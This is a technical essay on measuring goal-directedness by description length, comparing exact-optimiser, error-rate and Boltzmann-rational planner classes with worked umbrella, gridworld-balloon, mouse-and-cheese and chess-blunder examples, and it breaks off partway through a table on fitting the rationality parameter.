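# How the choice of planner class changes compression-based measures of goal-directedness

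## Setting up the measurement: a policy described by a utility function and a planner

Goal-directedness is the property of acting so as to bring about some outcome. Most people ascribe it readily to animals, hesitantly to thermostats and hardly ever to falling stones. One family of proposals counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that "it pursues utility U by means of planner P" describes its behaviour in fewer bits than a direct description does. The number of bits depends on which planners the description may mention, so a standing worry is that the choice of planners determines the result.

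### The terms

A commuter takes an umbrella on cloudy mornings and leaves it at home on clear ones. Her *policy* is the rule, possibly a random one, that gives her action in each situation. A *utility function* scores outcomes. Suppose that getting soaked scores −10, carrying an umbrella scores −1, and the umbrella always keeps her dry. A *planner* is a procedure that takes a utility function and returns a policy. The most familiar planner picks the action with the highest expected utility. If it rains on 60% of cloudy mornings and 5% of clear ones, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of −6 under cloud and −0.5 under a clear sky, while carrying it always scores −1. This planner therefore returns the commuter's policy. The planner and the utility function together make a *planner-utility pair*.

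This decomposition follows Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), in which the planner represents all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias. Suppose a commuter leaves her umbrella at home under dark clouds. She may not mind the rain, or she may mind it but plan badly in the mornings. The first explanation changes the utility function and the second changes the planner, but both fit the same behavior.

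The probabilities of rain are facts about the environment, not part of the utility function or the planner. The usual simplification is to supply them to every description being compared, without counting them toward its length.

### Why anyone would count bits

The motive comes from Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). His "intentional strategy" is to treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett's thesis is that a true believer is nothing more than a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way. Astrology is also a strategy for predicting people, but there are no "astrological systems", because a strategy's predictions must succeed for a system to qualify.

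Ten years later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, put the test in terms of bits. Sending a picture of 900 black and white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the picture is a row of black bars with a few stray dots, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has found that description. Goals would then be patterns of this kind in behaviour. His example is a chess-playing computer built out of trillions of flickering cells. One can predict its behaviour by calculating every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by asking what White's best move is.

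The trouble is that every policy is optimal for some utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann construct one that assigns 1 whenever the system does what its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, so anything that maximises it reproduces the policy. Beliefs can also be chosen to fit any behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves that one can always credit a system with the belief that it must act exactly as it does or else fail at its goal. The paper suggests that such explanations are rarely if ever fruitful, and it lists as a crucial missing piece Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others.

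Counting bits is an attempt to supply that piece. A utility function built by the recipe has to contain the policy. For the commuter, it must list what she does on every kind of morning, so the full description takes as many bits as the list, plus a few for the planner. The utility function "getting soaked is bad and umbrellas are a nuisance" contains no such list. With only two kinds of sky, the difference in length is negligible and the list may even be shorter, but with a thousand kinds of weather forecast the list is much longer.

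### From probabilities to code lengths

A planner that allows for mistakes gives each action a probability, and a standard result of information theory turns probabilities into bits. The codes in question are prefix codes: they give each possible message a string of 0s and 1s such that no string is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains that such codes and probability distributions are two notations for one thing. For every distribution Pr there is a code that spends

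length(x) = −log₂ Pr(x) bits

on message x, up to rounding, and every prefix code corresponds to a distribution (whose probabilities may sum to less than one). An event of probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one of probability 1/8 costs 3, and a certainty costs nothing. The reason is scarcity. There are only two strings of length one and four of length two, so short strings are a limited budget in the same way that high probabilities are. It also follows that if the data really come from Pr, no other code is shorter on average than the one built from Pr. A pair that misjudges the odds therefore produces a longer description.

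A two-part description adds the bits that state the pair to the bits for whatever the pair fails to predict:

L(P, U) − log₂ Pr(actions | P, U).

Suppose the commuter is less consistent than before and does what the utility function and planner recommend on 80 of 100 mornings. If the planner is assumed to slip one time in five, each morning on which she conforms takes −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, to encode, and each exception takes −log₂ 0.2, or 2.32 bits. The whole record takes about 72 bits, compared with 100 without any theory, at one bit a morning. That leaves 28 bits to specify the planner, the slip rate and the two numbers in the utility function. Over 1,000 mornings at the same rate, the number of bits available rises to 278, while the description of the utility function and planner hardly gets longer.

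The second term of the sum is well defined because, as Grünwald notes, there is only one reasonable code for data given a probabilistic hypothesis. The first term depends on the choice of code, since any particular hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". One safeguard is to fix the code before looking at the data, since afterwards it is always possible to give the observed record the codeword "1". Dennett makes a version of the same point about describing six pictures by naming them A to F. The system needs a name for every possible picture, not just these six, so the names have to be as long as the pictures.

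Fixing the code in advance prevents people from choosing one to get the result they want, but they can still reasonably disagree about which code to use. One person may find it natural to write utilities in terms of wetness and another in terms of umbrellas, so they will assign different code lengths to the same utility function. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) raises two further technical problems. Two-part codes are generally longer than the best codes available for the same set of hypotheses, and any continuous parameter, such as the slip rate, must be rounded to some precision, which shifts the balance between the two parts.

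A two-part code also leaves out how much work it takes to apply a pattern. Dennett imagined two observers of the same data, one with a simple pattern and a lot of noise, the other with an intricate pattern and little noise, and thought there might be no ground for calling either of them wrong. We can choose between them by adding up bits, which counts one bit of theory the same as one bit of error. But the first observer defended his pattern partly because it took less work to apply, and plain code length doesn't measure that.

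### The saving needs a baseline

The quantity of interest is the *saving*, or compression score:

saving = L(baseline) − min over pairs of [L(P, U) − log₂ Pr(actions | P, U)].

The *baseline description* describes the behaviour without mentioning a goal. Without a baseline for comparison, a short total description length is little evidence of goal-directedness. For example, the policy of a commuter who never takes an umbrella can be described in a few bits under any scheme, but we wouldn't conclude from this that she is single-mindedly pursuing a goal.

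The fairest baseline would seem to be the shortest direct description of any kind, because then nobody could complain of a rigged comparison. The length of the shortest program that outputs an object is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K. It depends on the programming language only up to a constant, and no program can compute it in general, but neither of these is the real problem. The real problem takes one line. Whenever P applied to U gives the policy π,

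K(π) ≤ K(P, U) + c.

A program that outputs the planner and the utility function becomes a program for the policy if we add the instruction "apply the first to the second". The length of that instruction is c, so a description of the pair can be at most c bits shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The same bound holds for a noisy record if both descriptions include the bits for the exceptions.

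*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that some program can interpret any goal-based description, so such a description can be shorter than the shortest program by at most the length of that interpreter. The paper also gives AlphaGo's policy network as an example of a system that is natural to describe in terms of goals, because a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. That contrast depends on using the list of weights as the baseline. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the moves, and that program may itself search for a win.

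The saving is also bounded from below. *Degenerate pairs* store the whole policy inside the planner or the utility function, so their descriptions are barely longer than the policy's. Under plain Kolmogorov complexity, the saving is therefore within a constant of zero for every policy. This makes it useless for distinguishing a stone from a chess grandmaster, so obtaining a saving requires a weaker baseline.

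### Baselines that leave room

The weakest baseline treats every available action as equally likely, so encoding a choice among n actions takes log₂ n bits. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this baseline for maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In its running example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give; one nat is 1.44 bits), which equals the full bit needed to encode the choice under the baseline. One that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, the same as the commuter's figure per morning. MEG doesn't count the bits needed to state the utility function and planner, so it corresponds only to the second part of the two-part code.

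The baseline is so weak that nearly any regularity can count as a goal. Under the same definition, a mouse that always moves left, regardless of the cheese, scores zero for a utility function that rewards getting cheese and the full bit for one that rewards ending up on the left. The score therefore depends on which utility functions are allowed.

Orseau and colleagues use a stronger baseline, a limited family of reactive rules. Their system moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A "device", in their vocabulary, is a table that looks up the next move from the last move and the kind of cell in front. That makes 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic tables, and they allow noisy ones too. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons and slips at some fixed rate. They average over all tables and over all goals instead of picking the best of each, which never gives a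 longer code than the two-part version with the same weights. Their figures, converted to bits, look like this beside uniform chance at two bits a step:

| Behaviour | Uniform chance | Reactive rules | Goal and planner | Saving over chance | Saving over rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 50 | 26.0 | 54.1 | −4.1 | −28.1 |
| Roundabout route to a balloon, 66 steps | 132 | 120.5 | 103.9 | 28.1 | 16.6 |
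| Random moves, 100 steps | 200 | 204.3 | 207.9 | −7.9 | −3.6 |

The roundabout route takes 66 steps where 36 would do, but describing it with a goal still saves 16.6 bits over the rules, even after counting the bits needed to state the goal. With equal prior odds, that saving gives odds of about 100,000 to 1 in favour of "agent". A different run, straight to another balloon, saves only 9.9 bits, partly because a simple reactive rule also fits it fairly well. The clumsier system gets the higher score, so the saving does not measure competence.

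Orseau and colleagues classify a system that turns whenever it meets a wall as a device, by a margin of 36.7 bits. They present it as typical purposeless behaviour, although they grant that one might be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls". This result deserves some suspicion because the only candidate utilities were the four balloons. Wall-avoidance was not tested, so the result does not rule it out.

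The remaining option is to count running time as well as length. In Levin's Kt, the best-known *time-charged complexity*, a program's complexity is its length plus the logarithm of its running time, so doubling the time adds one bit. A rule that has to search a whole game tree therefore no longer counts as simple. But if running time has the same weight for the policy and for the pair of U and P, the one-line argument still applies: the program that applies P to U is a program for the policy, and it runs no longer than the pair does. The pair can have an advantage only if the planner's running time is given less weight. Orseau and colleagues warn that if running time is counted for devices but the time spent solving the planning problem isn't counted for agents, "everything may look like an agent". They suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the weight of each bit of the utility function,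 but give no reason for a factor of two.

In each case, a saving is possible because the planner has something built in that the baseline lacks, whether regularity, foresight or computation. Dennett would have accepted some dependence on the baseline. As *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recounts, he imagined Martians who could predict human beings particle by particle, and who would no more need to attribute goals to humans than people need to attribute them to a thermostat. Measured against the Martians' baseline, a description in terms of goals would save nothing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong if it means that the numbers are a matter of opinion. Two people have to agree on the codes, the baseline and the planners before they compute a saving, but once they do, they will get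 the same result.

### The planner classes and the order of work

Dennett advised starting from the assumption that a system is perfectly rational and revising downward. Choosing a *planner class*, the set of planners that a measurement allows together with their adjustable parameters, means deciding how to revise. An *exact optimiser* always takes an action with the highest expected utility. An *error-rate planner* does the same, except that with a fixed probability ε it takes some other action, however much utility that loses. A *Boltzmann-rational chooser* takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value, so errors that lose more value are rarer, and the rationality parameter β sets how much rarer. A *resource-bounded search* looks for good actions within limits on depth, time or memory, and tends to go wrong where it reaches those limits.

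With these in hand the measurement goes as follows.

1. Fix the environment, the available actions, the code for utility functions and the baseline, all before looking at the behaviour.
2. Choose a planner class and a price for its parameters. Exact optimisers come first, then Boltzmann-rational choosers, then resource-bounded search.
3. For each candidate utility function, compute the policy that the planner returns, add the cost of the observed actions under that policy to the cost of the pair, and keep the pair with the smallest total. The baseline minus that total is the saving.
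4. Code the same behaviour under each class and compare the utility functions that win.
5. Take the utility function inferred under one class and test whether it still predicts the behaviour under another.
6. Loosen the class step by step to find the point at which every utility function fits.
7. Defend the class chosen, if possible on grounds that don't already assume what the system wants.

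## Coding behaviour with an exact optimiser

An exact optimiser always takes an action with the highest expected utility, so its code is simple to compute. For a candidate utility function, we find the best actions in every situation that the system met. If one action was best and the system took it, encoding the step takes 0 bits. If m actions tied for best and the system took one of them, encoding the step takes log₂ m bits, since the utility function ranks them equally and the usual convention is to spread the probability evenly. Every other action has probability zero and therefore an infinite code length, −log₂ 0, so a single such action rules out the utility function.

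### What ties and violations cost

Suppose a system starts in the bottom left corner of an open 10-by-10 grid, then walks nine cells right and nine cells up. If all four directions are treated as equally likely, each step takes 2 bits to encode, so the 18 steps take 36 bits. Now suppose we encode the path using an exact optimiser with the utility function "reach the top right corner as soon as possible". Naming one of 100 cells takes 6.6 bits. On each of the first nine steps, right and up are equally good, so the step takes 1 bit. After that, only up is optimal, so the remaining steps take no bits. The total is 15.6 bits.

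A more specific utility function gives a shorter code here. "Touch the bottom right corner, then go to the top right one" takes 13.3 bits because it names two cells, but it leaves no ties, so the total is 2.3 bits shorter. On a 4-by-4 grid, the more specific function takes 8 bits and the simpler one takes 7. The shortest code therefore comes from a utility function that the behaviour never violates and that leaves few ties, up to the point where removing another tie takes more bits than it saves. I doubt that most people would accept the result on the larger grid, since the system may care about the bottom right corner or may just have turned late.

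The code length also depends on the convention for ties. A staircase route (right, up, right, up) is equally fast, but it stays clear of the edge until the last step, so its ties take 17 bits to code instead of 9. If we spread the probability evenly over all 48,620 shortest routes instead of over the actions at each step, every route would take 15.6 bits. Real systems need not follow either convention. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also define the optimal policy as uniform over tied actions. They put a language model in grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Coding this choice as a fair coin flip takes 1 bit, when 0.91 bits would be enough on average, so the convention adds little to the code length here.

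Violations are a much bigger problem. The commuter from the previous section followed her utility function on 80 of 100 mornings, so an exact optimiser rules out "getting soaked is bad and umbrellas are a nuisance" as a description of her preferences. A constant utility function is still possible, because every action is optimal for it, but encoding her actions then takes 1 bit a morning, which gives no compression. The other option is to amend the original utility function with a list of 20 mornings on which she prefers the opposite. It takes 6.7 bits to give the number of exceptions (anything from 0 to 100) and 68.9 bits to give their dates, or 75.5 in all. The amended function gives a shorter description than the constant one if the original takes fewer than 24 bits to state, but it treats all 20 violations as things she wanted to do.

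### Why random behaviour doesn't compress

The general result behind these examples, given in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, is that every system is optimal for some goal, possibly a trivial one, but only deterministic systems are the *unique* optimum for a goal. The same three researchers, McGregor, timorl and Virgo, prove this in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). In their setup, a system's goal is to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once, and a theorist may attribute to it any belief about its surroundings.

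In the trivial case, the system believes it will never succeed whatever it does, so all policies, including its own, are equally good. If its policy is deterministic, the belief mentioned earlier, that the system must act exactly as it does or fail, makes that policy the only optimal one. Suppose the system believes that each step brings success with probability 3/4 until it first deviates from the policy, and that success is impossible afterwards. Keeping to the policy then succeeds with certainty, while any other policy has some chance of deviating before the first success and therefore never succeeding.

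This fails for random policies because a random policy is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs. At least one of them does no worse than the average, so the mixture cannot be the only optimum. (The argument assumes that all policies are available; with limited memory, a random policy can be uniquely optimal.)

An exact optimiser can describe random behaviour only through ties between actions. If a system flips a fair coin between up and right, and never goes down or left, its behaviour takes 1 bit a step to encode, which is the best any code can do. If a system instead goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, any utility function must either make the two actions tie, at 1 bit a step, or rule one out, which makes the code infinitely long if the system ever takes that action. The best code for this behaviour needs only 0.72 bits a step,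 but an exact optimiser can't match it because it can't make one action more likely than another without ruling the other out.

For deterministic behaviour the theorem has the opposite effect. Some goal always reduces the code length of the actions to zero, so only the length of the goal can distinguish one deterministic system from another. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* calls the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and names *Agents and Devices* as an approach that has to overcome it. The theorem is a problem for any attempt to recognise agents by whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal. It is less of a problem for a measure that counts the bits of the utility function or restricts the candidate functions in advance, because the theorem guarantees that a goal exists but puts no limit on its length.

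### Adding an error rate

Orseau and colleagues considered it more realistic to treat agents as only approximately rational, so they used an error-rate planner. Suppose n actions are available and m of them are optimal at a given step. The planner gives each optimal action the probability (1 − ε)/m and each of the others ε/(n − m). For a record of T steps with k errors, the probability of the whole record is

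∏ 1/m (over optimal steps) × ∏ 1/(n − m) (over errors) × (1 − ε)^(T−k) ε^k.

Nobody knows ε beforehand. One could estimate it and add the bits needed to state the estimate, but there is a neater way, which is to average over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. The integral of (1 − ε)^(T−k) ε^k is a standard one, the Beta function, and equals 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)], where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. Taking logarithms gives a code length with four parts:

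length = Σ log m (optimal steps) + Σ log(n − m) (errors) + log(T + 1) + log C(T, k).

The first sum is the code length for ties, as before. The second is the code length for identifying which wrong action the system took. The last two terms add up to the length of a message that gives the number of errors and then the steps at which they happened.

For the commuter, with two actions and no ties, the formula gives log₂ 101 + log₂ C(100, 20), which is 75.5 bits. This is exactly the description length under the exact optimiser with the amended utility function. (The previous section's figure of 72 bits assumed that we already knew the error rate; not knowing it adds the other 3.3.) Changing the planner class therefore changes the utility function but not the description length. In one description the commuter wanted to get wet on 20 mornings, and in the other she wanted to stay dry and made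 20 mistakes. Description length alone gives no reason to prefer the second. We prefer it because the list of dates looks like noise, which an error rate can account for.

Because the formula allows any ε up to 1, a system that never takes the optimal action is also easy to describe. A commuter who carries her umbrella only on clear days would score as high on "stay dry" as one who carries it only on cloudy days. Capping ε at the error rate of a random chooser would prevent this but make the integral less tidy.

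More important is what the formula leaves out. Nowhere does it mention how much utility an error loses.

### The balloon experiments

In the grid of walls and balloons from the previous section, the experimenters steered the system by hand through each sequence of moves. Each of the four candidate utility functions equalled 1 when the system reached its balloon and 0 everywhere else. Naming one of the four functions takes ln 4, or about 1.4, nats.

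The baseline is the set of reactive rules described earlier, in which the next move depends on the last move and the kind of cell in front. Its code estimates these rules from the moves made so far. The first time a situation occurs, each of the four moves has probability 1/4. If the system has made the same move all k times it has been in that situation, that move has probability (k + 1)/(k + 4) the next time. Six identical responses to one situation then take 4.4 nats to encode, compared with 8.3 if every move always had probability 1/4. Four situations met six times each would take 17.7 nats, close to the reported figure for 25 steps of circling.

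These are the code lengths in nats (three of the runs appeared earlier in bits). They do not include the adjustment for planning time that the paper discusses.

| Behaviour | Reactive rules | Goal and planner | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Rules, by 19.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Goal, by 6.9 |
| Detour to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.5 | 72.0 | Goal, by 11.5 |
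| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Rules, by 25.5 |
| Changing target, one fixed goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Rules, by 27.7 |
| Changing target, goal may switch | 64.5 | 30.3 | Goal, by 34.2 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Rules, by 2.5 |

The detour, which took 66 steps instead of 36, shows the benefit of including an error rate. If the system never bumped into a wall, each move took it one step closer to the balloon or one step further away, so it made 51 moves towards the balloon and 15 away from it. Under an exact optimiser, the first of those 15 would have ruled out the blue balloon as the goal. With the error rate, encoding the number and positions of the errors takes 37.4 nats, about half of the total, and the description that uses the goal is still the shortest.

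In the run with a change of target, the system heads for the magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. No single balloon explains this path, so with one fixed goal the goal-based description takes 92.1 nats, and the odds favour the reactive rules by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change, citing earlier work which found that people often do this. Their code assigns a probability of 1/(t + 1) to a switch at step t, so a switch at step 20 adds between 4 and 5 nats. (This doesn't combine well with the integral over ε, so they averaged over 50 fixed error rates instead.) The goal-based description falls to 30.3 nats, and the odds now favour it by even more than they had favoured the reactive rules.

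Both calculations used the same behaviour, baseline and four balloons. Enlarging the agent class was enough to change the answer to "is this an agent?" from almost certainly not to almost certainly. The switching agent's planner assumes at each step that the current goal will last forever, so the switch isn't just a fact about the utility function. An exact optimiser whose utility function valued magenta for a while and green afterwards would see the change coming, and wouldn't set off for a balloon it had no time to reach.

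I think the second answer is better, since a person watching the run would say much the same. But the comparison tends to favour the goals, because they could switch halfway and the reactive rules could not. Nobody tested a baseline that switches from one table of rules to another, though with a margin of 34 nats the result might well hold.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) notes that the experiments are narrow, staying within small gridworlds. Its own measure needs no hand-picked list of goals. It compares the probability of getting a policy by drawing a utility function at random and solving for a near-optimal policy with the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. The researcher must still choose a distribution over utility functions, though this choice is less conspicuous than the choice of four balloons. *Discovering Agents* (2022)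 objects that compression depends only on what a system actually does, and proposes asking whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Because the balloons never move in these runs, a system replaying a memorised route to the magenta balloon gets the same 11.3 nats as one that would have followed the balloon if it had moved.

### Utility functions that permit everything

Every policy is optimal for a constant utility function, so that function might seem to fit all behaviour perfectly and win any comparison that included it. If so, the experiments give sensible answers only because someone picked the four balloons by hand.

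A constant utility function permits every move but predicts none of them better than chance, because all four moves are optimal and each has probability 1/4. Encoding the 66-step detour with it would take 91.5 nats, compared with 72.0 for the balloons and 83.5 for the rules. A perfect fit would require either giving all four moves a probability of 1 at the same time, which no code can do, or adding a tie-breaking rule that contains the whole policy.

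Nearly constant utility functions don't cause problems either. Each balloon is one such function, with a reward in a single cell and zero everywhere else. The planner discounts later rewards, so it prefers shorter routes, and one rewarding cell is enough to rank the moves across the whole grid. If the cell carries a penalty instead, nearly every move ties and the code length stays close to chance level.

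A constant utility function would cause a problem in one case, the random run. Coding that run with uniform chance takes 138.6 nats, fewer than with either the rules or the balloons. Adding the constant utility function as a fifth goal with equal weight, and coding it with an exact optimiser, brings the goal-based description to 140.2 nats. That is shorter than the description using the rules, so the random walker is classed as an agent with no preferences, at odds of about four to one. This happens because the baseline does worse than chance on random moves. If the baseline includes uniform chance, a constant utility function can never produce a saving.

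### The average chess player

An average chess player is clearly trying to win but doesn't play optimally. The error-rate planner can allow for mistakes only if they occur at the same rate in every position and are spread evenly over all the wrong moves. The objection is that people don't make mistakes this way, and chess provides unusually good data for checking this.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used chess positions with at most six pieces on the board, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. A blunder is a move that turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. They had 24.6 million decisions in these positions from online games and 880,000 from international tournaments. For each position they calculated the share of legal moves that are blunders.

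In the data, players blundered much more often when a larger share of the available moves were blunders. Error-rate planners would not, because they blunder with probability ε wherever a blunder is possible. Increasing the share by 0.2 raised the error rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points, which is the gap between a weak amateur and a good one. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions where 90% of the moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did where 30% were.

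A simple model in which the player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder fits the curves fairly well. For the online players, c is about 15, which gives a blunder rate of about 3% in positions where 30% of the moves are blunders and about 38% where 90% are. No single ε comes close to both rates. An error-rate planner is more commonly defined as one that picks at random from *all* the moves with probability ε. Its blunder rate does grow with the share of blunders, but only threefold between these two cases, compared with thirteenfold in the model.

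If half of a player's decisions came from each of these two kinds of position, the best single error rate would be 20%, and recording whether each move was a blunder would take an average of 0.72 bits per move. Using the right rate for each kind would reduce this to 0.57 bits. Over a thousand moves, the difference would be about 150 bits, which is more than enough to change which utility function compresses the moves best.

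The same pattern appears in the gridworld study by Arghal and colleagues. Their language model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 ones, and its accuracy fell from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. In a version with a useless key, 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, though this figure rests on few errors, since about 97% of the moves were optimal. The researchers also decoded a map of the grid from the model's internal activations, and 57.9% of the mistaken moves were optimal on that map. Some of these mistakes may therefore come from wrong beliefs about the grid rather than poor planning, although the decoded maps were rough and a wrong map will make some bad moves look optimal by chance.

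Ties also cause difficulty in chess. If utility depends only on the result of the game, then every move that preserves the result is optimal, and in a position with 20 such moves the planner needs 4.3 bits to specify one. People are much more predictable than this. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network that correctly predicts 57.1% of human players' moves. But the network has 79 million parameters, so the record of moves would have to be very long before using it shortened the total description. It is also better at predicting sensible moves than mistakes. *Otter* (2026) reports that its model systematically underpredicts blunders, and calls this a limitation of all earlier models of human chess as well. We can predict fairly well when people are likely to blunder, but less well which blunder they will make.

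The objection still holds, but it doesn't make the average player look aimless. Such a player chooses sound moves far more often than chance, so "wants to win" would still save bits. However, some other utility function might save more. An error-rate planner counts every error equally, so the utility function that the behaviour violates least often gives the shortest code, however serious the violations are. For example, under one explanation of the commuter's 100 mornings, she made ten mistakes, each of which left her drenched and miserable. Under another, she made eleven, each of which meant carrying a slightly heavier bag than she would have liked. With an error-rate planner, the first explanation saves 3 bits more than the second.

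## Coding behaviour with a Boltzmann-rational chooser

If one action is worth v more than another, a Boltzmann-rational chooser is exp(βv) times as likely to take the better one, so it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Suppose that on a wet morning the commuter can take a light umbrella, a heavy one, which is 1 unit worse, or none at all, which is 10 units worse. An error-rate planner that errs one time in five takes each wrong option on 10% of mornings and loses 1.1 units on average. A Boltzmann-rational chooser with β = 0.2 loses about the same, but it takes the heavy umbrella on 42% of mornings and goes without on 7%.

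### Where the exponential comes from

If we know only a system's average utility, we can't tell which of many policies produced it. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to assume the most random of them, because any other would build in a regularity for which we have no evidence.

The entropy of a choice is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, the average number of nats that the best code needs for it. Let uᵢ be the utility of action i. We want the probabilities with the largest entropy, given that they sum to 1 and that the average utility Σ pᵢuᵢ equals some number u. With a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint (λ and β), setting the derivative for each pᵢ to zero gives

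−ln pᵢ − 1 + λ + βuᵢ = 0, and therefore pᵢ = exp(βuᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(βuⱼ).

β is the multiplier on the utility constraint, set so that average utility equals u. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the chooser approaches an exact optimiser that splits ties evenly. A negative β means the system does worse than chance. This is an argument about what to assume when we know little, and real systems may make mistakes differently.

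Encoding action i with the Boltzmann code takes ln Z − βuᵢ nats, so the average code length is ln Z − βu, which depends on the behaviour only through its average utility u. In the umbrella example, the best code for the error-rate planner's choices needs 0.92 bits a morning. The Boltzmann code with the same average loss needs 1.28 bits for them, the same as for the Boltzmann-rational chooser's own choices, even though the two planners go out without an umbrella at different rates.

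### Decisions in sequence

In a sequence of decisions, the value of an action depends on what the system does next, and a chooser that makes mistakes now will keep making them. Brian Ziebart and colleagues extended the derivation to this case by maximising *causal entropy*, the summed entropy of each decision given what the system knew at the time. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means an action may depend on past states but not on future ones.

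MacDermott and colleagues use this extension for MEG. At the last decision, the value Q of an action d in situation s is simply its expected utility. For earlier decisions, one works backwards:

Q_t(d | s) = E[ U_t + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q_{t+1}(d′ | s′)) ],

where s′ is the next situation and the sum runs over the actions d′ available there. At each step the chooser takes d with probability proportional to exp(βQ_t). The name for Q is the *soft Q-function*, because the logarithm acts as a blurred maximum: with a large β it is close to the value of the best next action. In general it equals the expected utility of the chooser's next choice plus the entropy of that choice divided by β.

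Suppose a mouse picks one of two rooms and then one of two doors. In room A, one door hides cheese, worth 1, and the other hides nothing. In room B, both doors hide cheese. An exact optimiser is indifferent between the rooms. With β = ln 4, the mouse opens the door with cheese in room A 80% of the time. Room A is worth 0.80 in expected utility plus 0.36 for entropy, or 1.16, and room B is worth 1 plus 0.5, or 1.5. The mouse therefore enters room B 62% of the time. Part of this preference makes sense, since the mouse can't pick an empty door in room B. The rest comes from the larger entropy bonus for having two equally good doors, which is harder to justify.

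To fit β to an observed policy π, one needs only the slope of the predictive accuracy as β changes, and the slope turns out to be

(expected utility of π) − (expected utility of the chooser with that β).

β should go up if the observed system gets more expected utility than the chooser, and down if it gets less. The fit is best when the two expected utilities are equal. Accuracy is a concave function of β, so this procedure cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. For an optimal policy the best β may be infinite, but the accuracy still converges to a finite value.

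### What MEG measures

MEG takes every average utility that some policy could attain, finds the most random policy for each, and asks which of these best predicts the observed behaviour. The score is how much better that prediction is than uniform chance:

MEG(π, U) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ],

with the sum running over decisions and n standing for the number of available actions.

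For the mouse that approaches the cheese 80% of the time, the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The two actions differ by 2 units, so a Boltzmann-rational chooser is exp(2β) times as likely to approach the cheese as not. The mouse is 4 times as likely, so β = ln 2, and the mouse and the chooser both get an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The average log-probability of the mouse's actions under this chooser is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin flip gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19 nats out of a possible 0.69.

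For sequences too, code length depends only on average utility, because the soft values of successive steps cancel in the sum. If every situation offers n actions, MEG is therefore ln n per decision minus the entropy of the most random policy that achieves the same utility. It measures how much randomness a system has to give up to reach that utility.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties:

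- Multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. (This includes negative numbers, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19.)
- The score lies between zero and the sum of ln n over all decisions. Uniformly random behaviour scores zero, and a policy that is the only optimal one reaches the maximum.
- If the system's decisions have no effect on the utility, the score is zero.

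*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* challenges the last property with the example of a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. All strategies are then optimal, so wandering about looks the same as seeking cheese. The score is zero, but the objection is that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true but seems harmless, because watching a mouse where there is no cheese gives no evidence about whether it wants any.

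A second case replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If every policy gets the same expected utility, the most random policy with that utility chooses uniformly at random, and the score is zero. This calculation doesn't require a definition of "affecting" the utility, although according to the essay, the result may depend on how one formalises that term.

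### The price of fitting β

It would be simpler to set β = 1 and let the utility function do the work. MacDermott and colleagues reject this because the score would then depend on the units of utility. With β = 1 and cheese worth ±1, the chooser goes to the cheese 88% of the time. With cheese worth ±2, it does so 98% of the time. The scores in nats for the two mice are:

| Mouse | β = 1, cheese ±1 | β = 1, cheese ±2 | β fitted |
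|---|---|---|---|
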